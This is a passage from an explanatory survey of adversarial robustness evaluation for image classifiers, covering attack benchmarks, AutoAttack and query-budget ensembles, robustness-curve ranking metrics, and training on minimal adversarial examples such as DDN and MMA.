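Some published scores also don't match the formula. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate of 5.2% equals the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The formula would give it a score of zero, but the extended version of the AttackBench paper lists its ℓ2 score as 66.2%. Scores for attacks with low success rates are therefore hard to interpret. This matters less for the top-ranked attacks,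 most of which succeeded on nearly every image.

### Which attacks lead

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 versions, counting each combination of program and norm separately. They used five networks and the full test set for CIFAR-10, and four networks and 5,000 images for ImageNet. They report 815 experiments, but the runs they list (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) add up to 650.

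The table lists the three attacks with the highest average index in each norm. "Targeted APGD" aims for several wrong classes in turn and keeps the result closest to the original input.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%; FMN 85.3%; VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%; FMN 87.5%; VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%; APGD 90.9%; FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%; PDPGD 97.3%; targeted APGD 94.8% |
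| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%; APGD 92.9%; targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%; targeted APGD 98.1%; basic iterative method 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%; APGD 97.5%; basic iterative method 94.6% | targeted APGD 99.2%; PDPGD 98.2%; FMN 98.2% |

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner, σ-zero, a gradient attack designed for that norm. VFGA, another sparse attack, is fast but succeeded on only 63.6% of the ImageNet images. In the other norms, the leading attacks are often within a point or two of each other. APGD and the basic iterative method do well even though they were designed for a fixed perturbation budget.

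When two attacks have close scores, speed may matter more than the difference in score. Among ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet, APGD scored 0.7 points higher than PDPGD but took about three times as long.

The choice of networks also affects the ranking. In ℓ2, ALMA scored 98.9% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 98.4% on the one adversarially trained with extra data, ahead of DDN on both. If AttackBench had used only those two networks, ALMA would have come first. But it scored 62.5% on the network trained for unseen attacks and 37.6% on the one with gradient obfuscation, which lowered its average to 76%.

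AttackBench ranks attacks that several of its own researchers helped design. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio worked on σ-zero, Rony and Ben Ayed on DDN and ALMA, and Pintor, Biggio and Roli on FMN. Rony and Ben Ayed also wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries with the best results. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the rankings. But the limit of 2,000 passes matches the 1,000 steps common in these researchers' papers, which probably suits their attacks' default settings better than those of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

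### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can affect an attack's score more than the choice of algorithm. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes at large perturbation budgets, before the search reaches smaller ones.

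A reimplementation can outperform the original code. On ImageNet, APGD scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞ with the original code, but 95.9% and 97.0% with AdvLib's. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio, which may explain the gap.

A library's implementation of an attack can also perform well in one norm and badly in another. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version of FMN matched the original in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In ℓ2, it averaged 54% over the five networks, compared with 91% for AdvLib's version.

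These failures are hard to notice because the programs run normally and return adversarial examples that are too far from the original images. Other failures are obvious because the program could crash, as in the projection step of Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN or when the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool processed images in batches. Only AdvLib allowed a separate budget for each image in a batch, which makes the search for each image's smallest budget more efficient.

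Cinà and colleagues advise users to check an attack's code before relying on it. They note that the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so a faulty test could help an unsafe system appear to meet that requirement.

### AutoAttack's fixed combination

No attack reached an average of 100% in AttackBench, so combining attacks should give smaller distances than any one of them. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is the standard combination for testing at a fixed perturbation budget. It runs APGD once with cross-entropy, then targeted APGD and targeted FAB against nine wrong classes each, with 100 iterations per run. Finally, it runs Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

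The four attacks fail on different networks. In Croce and Hein's tests of deterministic defences, targeted APGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while FAB trailed the best by as much as 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD with cross-entropy by 89.

One CIFAR-10 network tested with an ensemble of FAB, APGD and Square Attack used the same kind of defence as AttackBench's gradient-obfuscation network, keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB changed none of the network's decisions, leaving accuracy at 79.3%. Accuracy fell to 40.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.3% under targeted APGD and 20.4% under Square Attack. The attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, so at least one other attack succeeded on images that Square Attack had missed.

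Croce and Hein chose these attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated the choice, building ensembles from AutoAttack's components. According to Scionis and colleagues, this method still divides computation among attacks for only one perturbation budget.

### Building an ensemble for a query budget

Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, so each ensemble produces a whole robustness curve. Taking the smallest distance that any attack in their pool finds for each image gives a curve they call the attack frontier. Running the entire pool would take too long for routine use, so they try to get close to the frontier by dividing 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among attacks.

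Scionis and colleagues use a pool of seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and their own APGDmin, which comes in two versions with different losses. Each attack can have an ordinary run and targeted runs against nine wrong classes, and most can also have five random restarts. Each run lasts up to 1,000 queries. They recorded how the distance fell during every run on 17 networks, which let them calculate what any division of the queries among the runs would have achieved.

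There are far too many possible divisions to check them all, so a greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the change that raises the average index most per added query. Each change starts a new run or extends an existing one, in multiples of 100 queries.

Suppose attack A finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 3 after 800 queries, and attack B finds 2, 2 and 3 after 200. Their indices are 0.83 and 0.67. Together they find 1, 2 and 3, which gives an index of 1. The algorithm picks B first because B adds 0.33 to the index per 100 queries, while A adds only 0.10. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it can then add A and reach the frontier. With a limit of 900, it has too few queries left for A and ends with 0.67, although A alone would have given 0.83. Allowing shorter runs reduces this problem, but the algorithm still does not guarantee the best division of queries between attacks.

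The table shows how it divided the queries, adding up each attack's ordinary runs, restarts and targeted runs.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 | APGDmin 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | APGDmin 1,600; PDGD 1,400; ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin 2,900 |
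| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 3,200; FMN 800 | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

DDN led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking but received no queries here, while ALMA, which missed the top five on CIFAR-10, received a full run even in the smallest ensemble. The two studies used different networks, which may explain part of this. A strong attack also adds little to an ensemble if the other attacks already find equally small perturbations for the same images.

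Larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue to 12,000 without repeating any work.

### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks not used to build them, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The average index on these networks was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17. In ℓ0, where there is no AutoAttack result to compare with, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

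The next table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack in the other norms.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average index | Ensemble, average index | Networks where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Ensemble's margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 0 to 2.05 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | −0.04 to 4.75 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | −0.18 to 0.95 |

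The ℓ2 result is the most convincing, because even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks. In ℓ∞, every margin was below one percentage point, and six of the ten wins were by less than 0.4 points.

Such small margins may partly reflect how Scionis and colleagues reconstructed AutoAttack's curve. Because AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Nine of the budgets were based on the distances their own attacks had found, and the tenth was the usual benchmark budget. The straight lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve lies below them, and stronger where it lies above.

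At the usual benchmark budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ2, 10 in ℓ1 and 5 in ℓ∞, four of them ties. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in ℓ2 and 0.6 points more in ℓ1, but by 0.2 points less in ℓ∞.

This test favours AutoAttack in one respect, because Scionis and colleagues had optimised the ensembles for whole curves. But AutoAttack also used fewer queries, since it stops on an image once it has found an adversarial example. It averaged 192 to 7,006 queries per image on the 13 networks, depending on the network and norm. On one ImageNet network in ℓ∞, it reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% with 3,244 queries, while the ensemble reduced it only to 33.1% with 12,000. AutoAttack therefore remains the better choice for a single ℓ∞ budget, while the ensembles are more useful for whole robustness curves.

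Every attack in the new pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool cannot reliably test defences that obscure gradients. Most of their 13 test networks were adversarially trained, so the results provide little evidence about such defences. On the network that keeps only its largest activations, AutoAttack's strongest component was Square Attack, which is gradient-free, and the new ensembles contain no comparable attack. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool, which would require only a common way to count their queries.

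## Ranking models by minimal adversarial distance

An attack or an ensemble gives one distance per image for each model. To rank models, evaluators usually reduce each model's distances to a single statistic, and their choice of statistic can change the ranking.

### One set of distances, several summaries

Suppose model A has minimal adversarial distances of 0.2, 0.4, 2 and 2 on four images, and model B has a distance of 0.6 on all four.

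| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean distance | 1.15 | 0.6 |
| Median distance | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An attacker limited to perturbations of norm 0.5 can change half of A's decisions and none of B's. Raising the limit to 1 lets the attacker change all of B's decisions but still only half of A's. The mean and median both favour A, and neither shows that two of A's images are more vulnerable than any of B's.

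The median does not depend on how far the extreme values lie from the middle. If A misclassified its first image without any attack, its median would still be 1.2. A few large distances can dominate the mean, however. A model with distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4 has a mean of 1.075, well above B's, although three of its four images are very easy to attack.

In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each perturbation's ℓ2 length by the image's ℓ2 length before averaging. This gives dim images more weight, because their pixel values are close to zero. If A's two vulnerable images have length 5 and the other two have length 40, the mean relative distance is 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, so B now ranks first.

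The robustness curve shows all the distances, and the area under it is the mean distance. A's curve is at 100% up to 0.2, then 75% up to 0.4, then 50% up to 2, so the area is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.8 = 1.15.

### Curves that cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed comparing whole robustness curves instead of accuracy at one budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert showed how much the budget matters by attacking small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD in ℓ∞. The table converts their error rates to robust accuracy.

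| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranked first at a budget of 1/255 but last among the four robust methods at 8/255. Testing a few more budgets does not, in principle, stop the ranking from depending on which budgets are chosen. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the second is more robust at every budget in the second set. Of 22 recent conference papers they examined, 12 reported results for only one budget.

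When models are tested at a single budget, a training method can also overfit to it, scoring well by moving the decision boundary just beyond that budget for most images. The curves of two networks trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, which Risse and colleagues considered a possible sign of such overfitting.

Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in the rankings of 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They ranked the models under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget changed. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

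### The defence frontier

To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary best model. They first use their largest attack ensemble to estimate every model's distance on every image. For each image, they then take the largest of these distances across the models. The resulting curve is the defence frontier, and a model's Defense Optimality Index is

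index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Both areas cover budgets from zero to the point where the frontier reaches zero. For models A and B, the frontier's distances are 0.6, 0.6, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.3. A scores 1.15/1.3, or 88%, and B scores 0.6/1.3, or 46%.

No model's distance can exceed the frontier's, so the integration range covers every model's whole curve. The index is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's mean distance. The denominator is the same for all models, so the index ranks them exactly as the mean does, and a few very large distances can dominate either one.

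The scores also depend on which models are in the pool. Adding the model with distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4 raises the frontier's mean to 1.8, which lowers A's score to 64% and B's to 33% but does not change their order. Scionis and colleagues fixed and released their pool so that later scores would be comparable.

The integration range, by contrast, can change the ranking. Stopping the integration at a smaller budget has the same effect as capping every distance at that budget. B would score higher than A with any cap between 0.2 and 0.9, but lower with any cap above 0.9. The index sets no cap, so it counts robustness to perturbations far larger than an evaluator may care about.

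The index and robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank models differently. In ℓ∞, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest index, 87.7%, came third at the usual budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 67.9% and 67.8% for the two models ahead of it, whose indices were about 84%. In ℓ2, one model had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at a budget of 0.5 and an index of 59.5%, while another had a lower robust accuracy, 58.9%, but a slightly higher index, 60.4%.

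Comparing whole curves can also save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting the new model, since more queries can only lower its curve. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, so a stronger attack could still reverse the order.

### The case for a fixed budget

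If an attacker cannot exceed 0.5, B is the better choice, and A's higher mean is irrelevant. *RobustBench* ranks models this way, with a stated norm and budget for each leaderboard. According to the paper, the usual budgets are small enough that the correct label should not change, but Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the particular values.

The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on every submitted model, which makes the results comparable. If another attack reduces a model's robust accuracy further, they list that result too. They exclude models that standard attacks cannot test reliably, namely those with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop inside the classifier.

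Testing at a fixed budget can also require much less computation, because AutoAttack stops early on vulnerable images. On one CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues tested, AutoAttack needed an average of only 195 queries per image to show that robust accuracy was zero at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The leaderboard has not kept up with recent work. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 robust models on it, none from after 2024. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four categories. All four models use a method called MeanSparse.

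| Dataset and budget | Models listed | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

### Confident errors

A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that an attacker who may change an image by a certain amount has no reason to change it less, and will try to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class. They recommend minimal perturbations for studying a model's sensitivity and maximum-confidence attacks for testing its security.

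One example is the vision system of a humanoid robot, iCub, which recognises 28 objects. One version of the system rejected images whose internal features were far from those of the training images, but this defence worked only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the picture still looked nothing like it. The changes only started to become visible above an ℓ2 size of 150 to 200, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

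Confidence also matters when the attacker cannot see the model, which is why Carlini and Wagner's attack has the confidence parameter κ.

If any misclassification counts as a success, however, ideal attacks of both kinds give the same robustness curve, because a model can be wrong within a budget only if the minimal adversarial distance is no larger than that budget. The results differ when only confident errors count. An evaluator can then measure the distance at which the wrong class's logit leads by κ, but must first put the models' logits on a comparable scale.

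### Errors that small changes undo

Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels removes any change of less than half a level, which would erase at least half of the untargeted perturbations that ALMA prox found for the undefended Cityscapes network. Attacks can avoid this by rounding during the search, as DDN did, or by checking the label afterwards, as Carlini and Wagner did. The measured distance is then the distance to a valid image file.

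Points near the boundary are also easier to detect, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tends to be much larger there, as in the one-pixel example. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, trained a detector on such gradients and used it to find the pixels an attack had probably altered. Setting the most suspicious 5% of pixels to zero cut the attack success rate from 100% to 63.7%. Zeroing 10% also removed information the classifier needed, so success rates were higher, at 78% to 79% for DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN.

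Li and colleagues made those adversarial examples without accounting for the pixel removal. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the search, as Carlini and Wagner did with blurring. Even a fragile adversarial example gives a valid upper bound on the distance to the unprotected model's decision boundary.

### What people see

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people gradually increase a change to a photograph until they could just notice it, and analysed the responses of 42 participants. For a picture of a macaw, the median just-noticeable change had an ℓ2 norm of about 1,049 in the direction of a PGD perturbation, and about 4,402 when every pixel value changed by the same amount (8.5 brightness levels per value).

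Another test ruled out every ℓp norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a picture of a cat, all by the same amount. The median change at which participants noticed a difference was 37 levels when the altered pixels were around the eyes and 62 levels when they were scattered at random. Any ℓp norm would predict the same threshold in both cases, because the same number of values changed.

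Shirian and colleagues found that attacks of the same ℓ1 size can differ greatly in the largest change they make to any single value. When they limited this change across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the median largest change fell by 80%.

A slight rotation or shift can be almost invisible and still produce a large ℓp distance, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Conversely, a small change can alter the class people see, and a larger minimal distance is then undesirable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made changes of this kind that provably could not alter the model's decision. The model was wrong because it was too robust, and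 a ranking by minimal distance would place it higher for that robustness.

*RobustBench* accepts that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient. Another reply is to use a better distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between human judgements of adversarial examples and a version of LPIPS, the learned distance that ALMA can also minimise. However, Sen and colleagues found that distances based on a neural network's internal responses did not fit their data either. Both findings can hold because a distance can follow human judgements closely overall and still assign different sizes to changes that people find equally noticeable.

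A high rank in ℓp robustness does not mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet models. They generated 1,008 images, each of which two of the models classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each model agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images generated to make it disagree with another model, while an individual participant agreed with the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

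The models' average had to be close to 50%, because each human answer matches exactly one of the two disagreeing models. But no model did clearly better than the others, even though their robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants.

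### Robustness in another norm

The ranking also depends on the norm. The table gives the Defense Optimality Index that Scionis and colleagues measured for five CIFAR-10 models. In the norm it was trained for, each of the first four had the highest index of the 20 models.

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
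| ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

The model that ranked first in ℓ0 had zero robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget. A model trained against three norms together had more even scores but ranked only 15th in ℓ∞.

Two ResNet-18 networks from the same researchers allow a closer comparison. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 57.4%, and the one trained against ℓ2 attacks had 44.0%. At an ℓ1 budget of 12, the first had 4.4% and the second had 43.6%.

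Robustness carried over better on ImageNet. Three models trained against ℓ∞ each ranked among the top four of the ten in every norm.

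## Training models on their nearest adversarial examples

A minimum-norm attack can also help train a model. For each training image, the attack finds the nearest adversarial example. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the model classifies that example correctly, which moves the decision boundary away from the image. Each image gets its own perturbation size, which can grow as the model improves.

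PGD training, the usual form of adversarial training, sets one perturbation budget for all images and trains on the perturbation within it that gives the highest loss. With a budget of 0.3, an image 0.1 from the decision boundary is pushed far onto the wrong side, while an image 0.6 away becomes an example the model already classifies correctly.

(Papers on these methods often call the distance to the boundary the "margin". Here, the margin is still a difference between logits.)

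### How the distance depends on the parameters

Write θ for the model's parameters and x̂ for the boundary point nearest to an image x. If a small change in θ raises the margin at x̂ from zero to Δ, then x̂ is now on the correct side, and the linear estimate puts the new boundary further out by Δ divided by the dual norm of the margin's input gradient. The gradient of the distance is therefore

∇_θ distance = ∇_θ m(x̂, θ) / ‖∇ₓ m(x̂, θ)‖q.

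The derivation has three steps:

1. The point x̂ moves with the boundary, so its margin stays at zero: ∇ₓm · dx̂ + ∇_θm · dθ = 0.
2. Because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the margin falls fastest in the direction in which the distance grows fastest: ∇ₓm = −λ∇‖x̂ − x‖p, with λ positive. The gradient of an ℓp norm has dual norm 1, so λ = ‖∇ₓm‖q.
3. The distance changes by ∇‖x̂ − x‖p · dx̂. By step 2 this equals −∇ₓm · dx̂/λ, and by step 1 that equals ∇_θm · dθ/λ.

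In the toy classifier, raising the constant from 0.28 to 0.29 raises the margin by 0.01 everywhere, so the ℓ2 distance grows by 0.01/0.5, from 0.14 to 0.16. Raising the first weight from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the margin at any point by 0.01 times that point's first value. If we ignore the pixel range, the nearest boundary point has a first value of 0.416, and the formula predicts that the distance grows by 0.0083, compared with an exact increase of 0.0082. Using the original image's first value, 0.5, would give 0.01, so the gradient has to be taken at the boundary point.

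*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) derived a version of this formula for smooth norms. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proved it for every p from 1 to infinity. The ℓ∞ case needs a separate argument because that norm has no gradient where several coordinates of the perturbation tie for the largest magnitude.

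The formula also holds if x̂ is only the nearest boundary point in its neighbourhood. Training can therefore use an imperfect attack, but may then push back a part of the boundary that is not the closest.

### When a fixed budget moves the boundary the wrong way

Suppose an image's margin falls as 0.1 − δ when one pixel changes by δ, so the boundary is at δ = 0.1. With a budget of 0.3, PGD training tries to raise the margin at δ = 0.3, which is −0.2. A training step might change the margin to 0.04 − 0.5δ. The margin at δ = 0.3 is then −0.11, so the worst loss within the budget has improved, but the boundary has moved closer to the image, from 0.1 to 0.08.

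Ding and colleagues prove that the effect of training on the worst margin within a budget depends on how the budget compares with the image's distance to the boundary. If the two are equal, a step that improves the worst margin does not reduce the distance. If the budget is smaller, the step raises a lower bound on the distance. If the budget is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, so the distance can shrink.

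Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran one step of PGD training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from ordinary training and one from PGD training. They used FAB to find the nearest boundary points and the formula above to compute how fast the boundary was moving. On one network, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it, and on the other, 29.4%, even though the step had trained on those images.

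Very large budgets can stop PGD training from working. When Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 24/255, it classified only 10.9% of unaltered images correctly, about the same as random guessing. Raising the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data) increased this accuracy to 58.4%. This fits their analysis, since the budget starts below most images' distances to their nearest adversarial examples.

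### Fine-tuning on DeepFool's perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried training on near-minimal perturbations in 2015. They trained each of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on perturbed images only, at half the previous learning rate. They used the same perturbed images in all five epochs, whereas later methods recompute them as the model changes.

Fine-tuning on images perturbed by DeepFool raised robustness by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for the CIFAR-10 Network in Network. Fine-tuning with the larger perturbations from the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered it. To test whether size was the cause, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before fine-tuning, and robustness dropped as the factor grew. They explained that an oversized perturbation can change which digit an image shows. In one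 of their examples, an enlarged perturbation turned a 1 into something like a 7, but the image would have kept the label 1 during training.

The test errors on unaltered images follow the same pattern.

| Network | Trained further on unaltered images | On DeepFool examples | On fast gradient sign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
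| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The robustness gains are less certain than the test errors, because DeepFool both produced the training examples and measured the result. DeepFool overestimates the smallest adversarial perturbation by an amount that varies from network to network, so part of the 50% gain could come from a change in that error. The same paper reports a similar problem with the fast gradient sign method. When the Network in Network was fine-tuned on fast gradient sign examples at a lower learning rate, measuring robustness with the same method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

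### Adding an estimated distance to the loss

Two methods from 2018 put an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary into the training loss. *Deep Defense*, by Yan, Guo and Zhang, penalises small DeepFool perturbations. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, by Elsayed and colleagues, uses a linear estimate of the distance, computed at the original image.

The linear estimate is easy to compute but can be far too large. In the one-ReLU example it gives 0.3, while the true distance is 0.1. A model could also raise the estimate without moving the boundary, by flattening its margin around the training images. Xu and colleagues add that the method takes too much computation, because differentiating a gradient with respect to the parameters requires second derivatives. Ding and colleagues judged that neither this method nor a later one from the Deep Defense group had achieved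 strong robustness.

### DDN training and a mismatched comparison

At each step of adversarial training, Rony and colleagues attacked every image with 100 iterations of DDN, scaled down any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm exceeded 2.4 on MNIST or 1 on CIFAR-10 to that limit, and trained only on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, they first trained on ordinary images for 200 epochs, then used DDN for the final 30.

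These networks were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks under the three combined ℓ2 attacks, with 87.2% against 67.3% on MNIST and 67.6% against 56.1% on CIFAR-10. They were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Rony and colleagues acknowledged that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training, but argued that PGD training only approximates the theory in practice.

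However, Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against ℓ∞ attacks, and the comparison used ℓ2 attacks. Rony and colleagues downloaded the networks from that group's public code page, and Ding and colleagues, who tested networks from the same source, list them as ℓ∞-trained. Both papers report 98.53% accuracy on unaltered images for the MNIST network, and their CIFAR-10 figures, 87.3% and 87.14%, nearly match. The comparison therefore shows that training against ℓ2 attacks helps against ℓ2 attacks, but not that nearest examples are better training material than the worst examples within a budget.

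Ding and colleagues' own tests come closer to answering that question because they include networks trained with PGD against ℓ2 attacks. The table gives robust accuracy under many PGD attacks, some transferred from other networks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budgets 2 and 3): DDN | 99.0% | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| PGD at 2 | 98.8% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
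| PGD at 3 | 97.1% | 71.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (budgets 0.5 and 1): DDN | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% |
| PGD at 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| PGD at 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% |

In the original paper, the DDN-trained network led the ℓ∞-trained network by 36 percentage points on MNIST at a perturbation size of 2 (74.8% to 38.6%). Here, it leads the better ℓ2-trained network by 5 points, and on CIFAR-10 at a size of 0.5 it has no lead. It is as accurate on unaltered images as the network trained with PGD at 0.5, and more accurate than that network at a size of 1. But the DDN-trained networks were larger than the others, so even this advantage may not come from the training method.

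### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Ding and colleagues developed Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training from the theory. Their main theorem is that if x + δ* is the nearest adversarial example to an image x, a suitably small gradient-descent step that raises the margin at x + δ* also increases the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. For ReLU networks, where the smooth formula may not apply, they prove the weaker result that some change to the parameters raises the margin at that point, and that any such change increases the distance.

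Their objective treats correctly and wrongly classified images differently:

minimise Σ max(0, d_max − distance) over correct images + β · Σ loss over misclassified images.

Images farther from the boundary than the cap d_max contribute nothing to training. If the cap is 32/255, an image at 10/255 still counts, but one at 40/255 does not. For distant images, DDN training instead shortens the perturbation and trains on the resulting image, even if the model already classifies it correctly.

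The raw margin made training unstable because its gradient jumps whenever the highest logit among the wrong classes switches to a different class. Ding and colleagues replaced that highest logit with a smooth function, the logarithm of the sum of the wrong classes' exponentiated logits. The resulting soft margin is zero where the correct class has a probability of one half. With more than two classes, the correct class can still have the highest probability there, so the soft boundary is never further away than the real one, and increasing the distance to it raises a lower bound on the true distance. The training step minimises cross-entropy at the soft boundary instead of the soft margin. The cross-entropy gradient there is half the soft margin's for every image, so using it does not change the images' relative weights.

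However, the training step leaves out the denominator in the formula for the gradient of the distance, so Xu and colleagues object that it does not properly follow that gradient. The direction is still right for any single image, but the step weights the images incorrectly relative to one another. An image whose margin slopes gently at the boundary should count for more, because the same rise in its margin moves the boundary further.

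To find the nearest example, MMA training records each image's last known distance. It runs PGD with that distance as the budget (10 steps on CIFAR-10, 40 on MNIST), then uses ten bisection steps to find where the soft margin reaches zero along the direction PGD found. Bisection can correct only the perturbation's length, so any error in its direction remains.

When CIFAR-10 networks were trained on this objective alone, their loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding adversarial examples. Ding and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss on unaltered images, with a weight of one third, which made the loss steeper and the training attack stronger.

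### How MMA's lead disappeared

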